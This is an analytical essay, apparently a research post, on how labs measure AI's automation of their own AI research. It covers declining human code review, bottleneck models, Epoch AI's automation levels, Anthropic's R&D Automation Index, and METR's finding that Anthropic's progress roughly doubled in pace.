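The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded mostly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
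| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Silent approvals, in which a person accepts a change without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. Most of the lost human review was therefore review with written comments. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it didn't measure this loss.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and the share of pull requests they merged slipped only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent. These measures would miss faults nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to modify in two years. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. Even there, the gain from adopting AI was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 per cent, and not statistically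 significant, in older ones.

Human attention to code has also fallen elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI received a human review. The rate for those with a trace was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Review comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those that seemed to be entirely human work, though some of those probably contained AI code that left no trace.

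*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who had written little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect a careful reviewer to read those contributors' changes most closely.

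### How much of the gain reaches the finished product

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what happens after the code is written, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group included undetected AI users.

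One study tracked commits (saved batches of related changes) and releases (packaged versions of the software). Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to about 140 per cent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases by 30 per cent.

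Comparing 180 with 30 per cent slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because they can't release software directly. The fairer comparison is between 140 and 30 per cent, which is still a large drop. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss.

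Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

To explain the loss, Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily extra AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means that extra AI output is useless without more human effort, and higher values mean that one can increasingly replace the other. Their estimate was 0.25. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so their data imply a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law does. In the simplest version of such a model, an elasticity of 0.25 turns the formula into:

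S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s³)^(1/3)

When coding is 40 per cent of the work and becomes 8 times as fast, the work as a whole now goes 1.19 times as fast instead of 1.54, and speeding up coding further adds almost nothing. A likely reason for the tighter bottleneck is that people have to test, review and release the additional code.

We can't infer from these figures how much faster a frontier lab improves its models. Many GitHub developers work on small projects in their spare time, while a lab has paid staff whose job is to get improvements into the next model. The lab's final step, a large training run, is also much more expensive than a software release.

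### Too many ideas and too few chips

Agents can produce ideas for experiments much faster than a lab can evaluate them. If a team can run 20 medium-sized experiments a month and has 40 ideas, it can choose among them in a meeting. With 400 ideas, spending 15 minutes on each would take 100 hours. The 20 experiments chosen from the longer list could be much better, but only if the team can recognise good ideas in 15 minutes.

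Agents can do a first round of sorting, but relying on them brings back the problem of research taste, because an agent that ranks ideas badly may discard the best ones before a person sees them. Anthropic suggests that spotting and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have.

Scarce compute makes the choice harder, because the chips that run a team's agents could also run its experiments. OpenAI says that compute may become a more important constraint as others diminish. Its researchers may already feel the scarcity. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was a larger share of headcount than of compute, which hints that many would rather lose a share of their colleagues than the same share of their compute.

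### Combining the work of many agents

Two agents can make changes that are each sensible but fail when combined. One might rename a setting while the other writes new code that uses the old name. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of agents. Four agents working on the same code form 6 pairs, while 40 agents form 780. If each agent makes one change and any two changes have a 1 per cent chance of conflicting, four agents will usually have no conflicts, and 40 will have about eight on average.

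The volume of code also strains shared systems. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

Finding enough useful work for agents is difficult too. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that moving from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents brings a large gain. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40 agents, but he doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day.

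Lambert adds that agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions. This can greatly reduce the benefit of running many agents. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 agents succeeds is 98.5 per cent. If all 40 try the same approach, the chance is still 10 per cent.

Lambert wrote this in March 2026. By October, some OpenAI researchers were running sixteen or more agents at once. Other agents had started some of these agents, so researchers had already handed over part of the coordination. OpenAI's count doesn't measure how much the sixteenth agent contributed.

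### Who still understands the work

OpenAI's researchers now take fewer technical problems to their colleagues. Fewer people attend office hours, and support channels are quieter. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* presents this as a gain, because agents resolve infrastructure problems that once required specialist support. Researchers no longer wait for specialists, who have more time for other work. One team stopped its office hours to concentrate on other improvements to its systems.

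The same change could also be a loss. When thirty researchers bring the same problem to a support team, the team learns that a tool is broken and can repair it for everyone. If thirty agents each work around the problem privately instead, the tool may stay broken. A count of support posts doesn't show which is happening. It would help to know whether faults that affect many teams now take more or less time to fix.

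Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. About half reported no change in how their team collaborated. Others had begun to take most of their questions to Claude, and one put the share at 80 to 90 per cent. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to him less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, and the answers weren't anonymous, so staff may have played down their complaints.

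Several people also missed what they used to learn by accident. An engineer tracking down a bug reads a good deal of unrelated code and remembers some of it when something else breaks. Claude often goes straight to the fault, so the engineer reads less of that code. This creates what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose it by relying on Claude. Some engineers do certain tasks by hand to stay in practice.

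Losing this understanding may slow a lab down later, apart from any safety risk. One Anthropic employee wrote in 2026 of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Measures of output are unlikely to show the problem until such a day comes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing people's understanding directly.

### Lossy self-improvement

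Lambert uses constraints like these to argue against a rapid takeoff. He writes that recursive self-improvement can occur only if models keep producing better models, each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and friction doesn't erode the gains. He expects AI to become central to AI development but thinks friction will undermine all three conditions. Under this "lossy self-improvement", as he calls it, progress would be closer to linear than exponential.

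Lambert argues that running more agents brings diminishing returns and that the research they can automate is too narrow. An agent can reduce a model's error in predicting text, but that doesn't guarantee that users will find the model more helpful. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of good post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers get many methods to work together, which is a different skill from improving one score. He also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of models, caused excitement but never changed his own job.

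The 90 per cent figure is an experienced researcher's impression, not a measurement. The broader claim about friction has better support, since studies by He and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues both observed coding gains that later stages did not fully absorb. But neither study shows that the friction is permanent. One reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the limit in his argument was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Another suggested that labs might turn much of their research into tasks that are easy to verify, then use vast numbers of agents on them with little friction.

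This reply is consistent with Amdahl's law, because automating another step raises the limit on the overall speedup. In the example where review had grown to 20 per cent of the original cycle time, the whole cycle ran 1.33 times as fast as before. If automated review cut that share to 2 per cent, the cycle would run 1.75 times as fast. If agents sped up all but 5 per cent of the original cycle by a factor of 8, it would run 5.9 times as fast.

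At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing 84 per cent of pull requests by April 2026, yet the time from first commit to final decision had increased. The company had only recently begun to let some changes through on an AI's approval alone, which reduced the delay for many of them. Automated review saves little time if a person must also approve the change, and removing that person is safe only if the automated reviewer is good enough.

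Demirer expects AI to relieve many of the later bottlenecks too, except in processes that depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A frontier lab has many such processes. For example, deciding whether a new training method is safe to combine with five others may depend on what happened in a run two years ago, and on finding the colleague who remembers it. A good shared record would give agents some of that knowledge, so AI may relieve some of these bottlenecks as well.

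Lambert's remaining source of friction is company politics. Research leaders decide which projects get compute, and he thinks they are unlikely to hand models billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from start to finish. He considers this friction small but permanent. Better models alone wouldn't remove it, because leaders could still choose to keep those decisions for themselves.

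## How is the automation of AI research measured?

Labs measure the automation of their research mainly by counting what agents do, testing which tasks agents can complete, asking staff how much AI helps them, and estimating the share of the work that AI performs. The results can differ widely even within one company. In 2026 Anthropic's typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code as in 2024, its research staff estimated that AI had raised their output about 4-fold, and Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI R&D. All three figures could be accurate because they measure different things, but none of them shows how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

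### Counting activity

Activity is easy to count because computers log it automatically. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI's figure for the same month was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic compared its agents with employees in general and OpenAI used only the staff of its research organisation.

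Agent hours can also fall when agents get better. If a new model does every task in half the time and people give it the same tasks, a ratio of 6 to 1 drops to 3 to 1.

Much of what agents produce may go unread. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Counting tokens or hours gives an unread report the same weight as one that settles a question. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a company total, because changes in staff can't explain the rise. However, some people may have adopted a tool just as they began a project that needed a lot of code.

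Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a simple model to examine what the growth in code implies about research. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week coding and half on other work, and every project needs a fixed amount of both. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole week on the other work and finish twice as many projects, so total code would at most double.

Anthropic's engineers produce 8 times as much code, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for them. They may be writing far more code per project, with little benefit from the extra lines. Or they may be using code to replace other kinds of work, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. The research gain would be small in the first case and could be large in the second, but counting lines of code isn't enough to determine which case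 applies. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Testing agents on research tasks

A success rate is closer to what people want to know than a count of hours. Some success rates come from real work, such as OpenAI's estimate that agents complete 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give them. Others come from benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks, so the results don't depend on what researchers choose to delegate. But benchmark tasks have to be small and self-contained enough to score. Epoch AI contrasts benchmark tasks such as fine-tuning a small, old language model with real work such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success.

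CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published study from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a prerequisite for original research, as Anthropic says, but even a perfect score does not show that a model can choose a research question or design experiments, because the original researchers had already done both.

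OpenAI's RSI Index gives each model a percentage score. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent. These scores don't measure how close OpenAI is to recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI defines RSI as a process by which AI accelerates AI development, and such a process has no endpoint. Full RSI does have one, but reaching it may depend on abilities that the index leaves out. If a model scored 100 per cent, the index could no longer measure further progress, as happened with CORE-Bench, but the model might still be unable to choose a research direction.

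Equal gains in a score also may not be equal steps towards automation. For illustration, suppose the score were a model's chance of completing any one step of a research project, and the project had ten steps that all had to succeed.

| Score | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 41.7% (GPT-5.5) | 0.02% |
| 57.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.4% |
| 74.1% (another gain of the same size) | 5% |
| 90% | 35% |

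In this example, AI would complete almost no projects without human help while the score rose from 42 to 58, and then a great many as it approached 100. If people could repair a failed step, the lab would benefit much earlier. The index is useful for comparing models on the same tests, but forecasting when research will be automated requires a separate argument about what each score makes possible.

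### Asking the people who do the work

Staff know things about their work that logs don't record, such as whether an agent's suggestion saved them from a mistake. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower.

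To estimate how much AI has increased their output, people have to imagine how the same weeks would have gone without it and decide what counts as output. In a 2025 study of its staff, Anthropic found that 8.6 per cent of tasks in Claude Code were small improvements, such as tidying code, that people would usually have put off. Someone who completes four times as many tasks has not produced four times as much value if they would previously have judged many of those tasks not worth the time.

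METR's 2025 randomised trial is the best-known evidence that people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be badly wrong. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI.

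The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show what agents can do now. Its finding about self-assessment is more likely to still hold. The developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimated 4-fold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but the calculation gives some idea of how far off a sincere estimate could be.

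METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data from a follow-up trial on how much AI speeds up software developers. Because AI had improved, some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least, so the trial would have underestimated its benefit. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than in early 2025, but could not reliably say how much.

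Surveys become more attractive as trials become harder to run, but METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

OpenAI's question about what researchers would give up to keep their agents avoids asking for a multiple. The median answers, 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount, can nevertheless be turned into one. If someone is only just willing to give up a share *f* of their team, then the remaining people with agents must do as much as the whole team would without them. If output is proportional to headcount, the implied uplift is:

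uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

With *f* at 40 per cent, the uplift is about 1.7. The same calculation for compute gives about 1.4. A researcher who believed that agents made everyone 4 times as productive should have been willing to give up 75 per cent of the team.

The gap between 1.7 and 4 partly reflects differences between companies and models. Researchers may also value colleagues for more than their output, or have assumed they could still use older agents if they gave up the frontier ones. But asking about a trade makes people consider everything a colleague contributes, including judgement, whereas asking about output may bring to mind mainly the tasks that agents do quickly. I am therefore wary of taking either number literally.

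### Epoch AI's automation levels

The remaining approach is to measure how much of the work AI performs. In June 2026, Epoch AI proposed a scale that describes how people and AI divide a task, along with its list of more than sixty research tasks. The examples in the last column are invented, and all concern an engineer who needs to find out why a training run crashed.

| Level | What AI does | Example |
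|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The engineer reads the logs alone |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs, and the engineer tests possible causes |
| AL3 | Collaborates, doing large parts under close direction | The engineer tells an agent which settings to test and interprets the results |
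| AL4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request | The engineer asks an agent to find the fault, corrects it once and approves the repair |
| AL5 | Works autonomously from start to finish | An agent notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run |

When an agent "leads" a task at AL4, a person still sets the task, supervises and corrects the agent, and approves the result. An agent could lead every task in an experiment without having had any part in deciding to run it.

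Epoch AI and Anthropic define the top level, AL5, differently. Epoch AI defines it as work with "little or no human involvement", whereas Anthropic reserves it for work with no human in the loop. A task that needs one quick human approval could therefore reach AL5 under Epoch AI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

Epoch AI suggests that internal benchmarks could improve on its own subjective ratings, and hopes that a better version could produce a trend to extrapolate. But forecasting an intelligence explosion from that trend would require knowing which tasks AI must automate to start one, which Epoch AI says could be tricky.

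### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure in the most detail:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. Of these, 378 were the most specific kinds of task, and the others were broader categories.
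3. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model used this research to assign automation levels.

The results for August were:

| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|
| AL5 | None |
| AL4 | 26% |
| AL3 | More than about 64% |
| AL2 or below | Less than 10% |

Anthropic reports that AL3 and above together exceed 90 per cent, and the figures in the last two rows are inferred from that total. In February, the share at AL4 had been under 1 per cent.

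The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is steep, but a scale with a few broad levels exaggerates some changes and hides others. If agents went from doing slightly less than half of many tasks to slightly more than half, and this moved those tasks from AL3 to AL4, the index would jump although the work had changed little. An equally large improvement within AL3 would not affect the share at AL4. Publishing how tasks are spread within AL3 would help show whether another jump is likely, as it would be if a large group were just below AL4.

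The source of the tasks may also bias the results. Agents leave detailed logs, while two researchers who decide in conversation to drop a project may leave no record. A sample of written records could therefore overrepresent agents' work and underrepresent human judgement. Using July records also complicates the comparison with February. If Anthropic rated both months on the same list, the list would omit work that people did in February but had stopped doing by July, and include work that existed in July only because agents made it practical.

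A score of zero at AL5 does not rule out a large acceleration of AI research. In its review of the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate greatly before full automation. A lab where AI led 90 per cent of tasks and people approved every result could move much faster than before and still score zero at AL5.

### How the weights change the answer

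To turn ratings of individual tasks into one percentage, Anthropic has to decide how much weight to give each kind of task. Suppose AI leads three of a lab's ten kinds of research task. If every kind counts equally, AI leads 30 per cent of the work. If the lab instead weights them by staff hours, and those three kinds take up 12 per cent of the hours, AI leads 12 per cent.

Automation changes how long staff spend on each kind of work, so weighting by hours, which sounds more sensible, gives a result that depends on when the hours are counted. Suppose that before the lab had agents, its staff spent 48 hours on the three kinds of work that AI now leads, and the same 88 hours as now on the others. Those three kinds would then have made up 48 of the 136 hours, or 35 per cent, which is a third answer for the same lab on the same day.

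| How the lab weights its tasks | Share of work that AI leads |
|---|---|
| Every kind of task counts equally | 30% |
| By the hours people spend on it now | 12% |
| By the hours people spent on it before agents | 35% |

If a lab weights tasks by the human hours they currently take, tasks count for less as agents get better at them, and a task that no longer needs any human time drops out of the total. Fixed weights from before automation avoid this problem, but they don't cover new kinds of work. Weighting by agent hours can overstate automation instead, since a lab could raise its score by leaving agents running on easy tasks.

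The result also depends on how a lab divides its work into tasks. Launching a training run might count as one task at AL3. If the lab splits it into writing the configuration file, checking the file and deciding whether to launch, the first two tasks might be at AL4 and the third at AL2. If every task counts equally, two thirds of the same work is now counted at AL4. Epoch AI split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This is a good way to expose human decisions hidden inside larger tasks, but it doesn't determine how many parts a task should be split into.

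Neither IT之家 nor Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports how Anthropic weights its 378 kinds of task. Without the weights, readers can't convert the 26 per cent into a share of researchers' time or compare it with another lab's figure. If Anthropic keeps the same tasks and weights from month to month, the trend is more informative than the level, although changes in the rater could still distort the trend.

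### Models that grade their own work

Using Claude as the rater makes the index practical, because people would take months to read the records of 15,000 tasks and the index is most useful if the lab can update it often. Claude can also apply one rubric throughout, while different human raters might distinguish AL3 from AL4 differently.

Claude may consistently err in one direction because it has to infer from written records who made the decisions. If a researcher rejects three plans in conversation and then types the fourth into an agent's prompt, the record shows only a high-level request followed by a lot of work from the agent. A separate Claude rater reduces the influence of any one session, but it may misread such records in the same way. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate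 AI's work and the lack of a standard method across labs.

A modest rating error could change the headline figure substantially because so much of the work is at AL3. If the rater wrongly placed one in ten AL3 tasks at AL4 but made no other errors, the true share at AL4 would be about 19 per cent, not 26.

A constant error of this kind can't explain the whole rise since February. If the rater had wrongly promoted a tenth of all lower-rated tasks then too, it would have put about 10 per cent of tasks at AL4 in February, but it put under 1 per cent there. The error could have grown since, however. Most tasks in February may have been far below the boundary and so easy to rate, and the rater has more chances to make mistakes as more tasks approach the boundary. The rise therefore probably reflects a real change in how people at Anthropic work, but its exact size depends on how the rater treats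 borderline cases.

The usual way to validate a rater is to have people who know the work independently rate a random sample, then compare their ratings with the rater's. Two people need to rate some of the same tasks, because if engineers often disagree about whether a task is at AL3 or AL4, the model's agreement with either one is weak evidence that it rates accurately. Anthropic could also include tasks that people are known to have led, much as it checked the judge in its next-step test on moments when researchers had chosen well.

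### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor could check the index by examining a random sample of tasks. If AI had led 26 per cent of a sample of 400, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The auditor would have to draw the sample from the complete records, because a lab that supplied the tasks could unintentionally leave out awkward ones. Each task should come with its original records and access to the people involved, so that the auditor could ask about decisions that nobody wrote down.

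Removing the dates from the records would make the measured trend more reliable, because a rater who knows that a task comes from August may expect more automation than in February. The auditor would also need the full task list, the weights and the instructions given to Claude, to check whether reasonable alternatives change the result. The choice of weights hardly matters if the share at AL4 stays between 22 and 30 per cent under several sensible weightings, but if it ranges from 12 to 35 per cent, as in the invented lab, Anthropic should publish the range.

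Independence is especially important because a lab has reasons to want the number to be higher or lower. A high figure helps market Claude to customers, but evidence of rapid automation may bring stricter safety obligations. Anthropic says its planned outside evaluators will monitor key metrics such as these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

In its recent work at Anthropic, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's own findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions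 make METR's work harder to check but defended them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish, who could see all of it, wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

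## Has AI assistance made AI progress faster?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, at least on tasks that are easy to score, and AI assistance is probably the main reason. Both conclusions come from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data in 2026. Some of the evidence for the faster pace is public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that AI caused it.

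The pace of AI progress is not, by itself, a measure of how much AI assistance helps. Models can improve faster because a lab has bought more chips or had one very good idea. AI can also help a great deal without speeding up progress, if new methods are getting harder to find and the help only offsets that.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. The newsletter thezvi quotes much of the text in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR received scores for unreleased Anthropic models, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, compute figures for many kinds of training, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that agents had done alone. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too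 sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, most of the project's staff hold this view, and they still disagree among themselves.

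METR's staff considered a clear acceleration surprising. New methods bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute, so unless compute's contribution grew faster, other inputs would have to increase remarkably. Suppose, for example, that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more compute and half from better methods. If compute's contribution continues at the same rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

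### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is a set of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The index therefore combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different tests. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

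expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* equal to 1, a model whose ability is 2 points above the difficulty scores 88 per cent, and one 4 points above scores 98 per cent. The second model is much more able but scores only slightly higher, so the method relies on harder benchmarks to tell them apart. Anthropic's version includes some benchmarks that outsiders can't see.

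METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The scores include three models that Anthropic has not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Model 2 also seems to be better at research than Mythos Preview. It scored 62.8 per cent on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

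METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, almost every version still showed the pace roughly doubling, so one odd benchmark or model is unlikely to have produced the result. But every version shares the index's bias towards tasks that a computer can score.

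This bias could make the estimate too high or too low. AI may have improved less at messier work than the index suggests. On the other hand, METR points out that AI's scores on maths benchmarks haven't accelerated much, although AI systems have recently made progress on mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. METR also suspects that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast mainly by comparison.

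### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic is using more compute every year, but the earlier trend already included that growth. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR thinks these can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is stronger for hiring and data than for a breakthrough, which can lead to a year or more of follow-up improvements.

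The interviews gave more direct evidence. One researcher said the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, though researchers working on several parts of the training process reported early signs of agents contributing on their own.

The timing also seems to fit the idea that AI helped, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and if so, the coincidence in October 2025 is weak evidence that AI sped up progress. A pace that rose during 2026 as agents took on more of the research would be stronger evidence, and METR did find that AI's contribution had grown over time.

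Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the idea that AI's role came later. When the company announced the model in April 2026, the model's index score was well above the earlier trend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*). Those researchers had older, weaker models that gave them no significant help, so the finding doesn't apply to models that Anthropic developed with Mythos Preview itself.

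Estimates of uplift, meaning how much more people produce with AI, are less useful here than they appear.

| Estimate | What became faster or larger | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| An outside writer, start of 2026 | Research engineering | 1.4 |
| The same writer, shortly before the Mythos announcement | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | A researcher's total output at Anthropic, from coding agents alone | More than 2 |
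| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | Respondents' own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 |

The first two estimates come from the essay *My picture of the present in AI*. The third is from Kwa (2026), who assumed that each line of code is as good and concise as before. In the October polls, staff reported about double the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

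According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had already found that Anthropic counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and recommended that the company also report other kinds of evidence.

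The two engineering estimates are more useful for judging when AI affected progress than how much. If engineering went only 1.6 times as fast in spring 2026, and engineering is one part of research, AI could hardly have doubled the pace of progress by then, and most of its effect on that pace would have to come later.

### What the 80 per cent is a share of

METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI. This is a share of the extra pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, the extra is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it:

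AI's added contribution = 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8

Without this contribution, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI has therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2) and accounts for 40 per cent of current progress (0.8 / 2). If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply rather than add, the speed-up is nearly the same, because 80 per cent of a doubling is then a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

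The 80 per cent matters less if the acceleration is small.

| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's added contribution | AI's added contribution as a share of current progress | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40% | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53% | 2.1 times |

These figures leave out the help AI gave before October 2025. Anthropic's staff had Claude Code from February of that year, so the earlier pace includes some AI assistance. A lab that stopped using AI altogether might fall below 1.2.

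The table also keeps the 80 per cent fixed while the pace varies, although METR is very unsure of both. If the pace doubled and AI caused only half of the increase, AI would have made progress 1.33 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic's cuts to the public version included:

- the detailed description of the data METR had seen;
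- most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate;
- the analysis of what might slow further progress.

The public can therefore examine part of the case that progress became faster, but has to rely on METR's judgement about how much of the change AI caused. METR acknowledges that people have to do this far more than is ideal. Its position also looks more certain from the number 80 than it is, because its staff and Anthropic's both struggled to combine the evidence into a single account.

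Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions partly by saying that the details are commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is useful because he can see the evidence, but it isn't independent confirmation.

### A faster pace or one large jump

The philosopher Toby Ord offers another explanation for the index scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds that the scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 implies that the jump equalled about six months of progress at the old pace.

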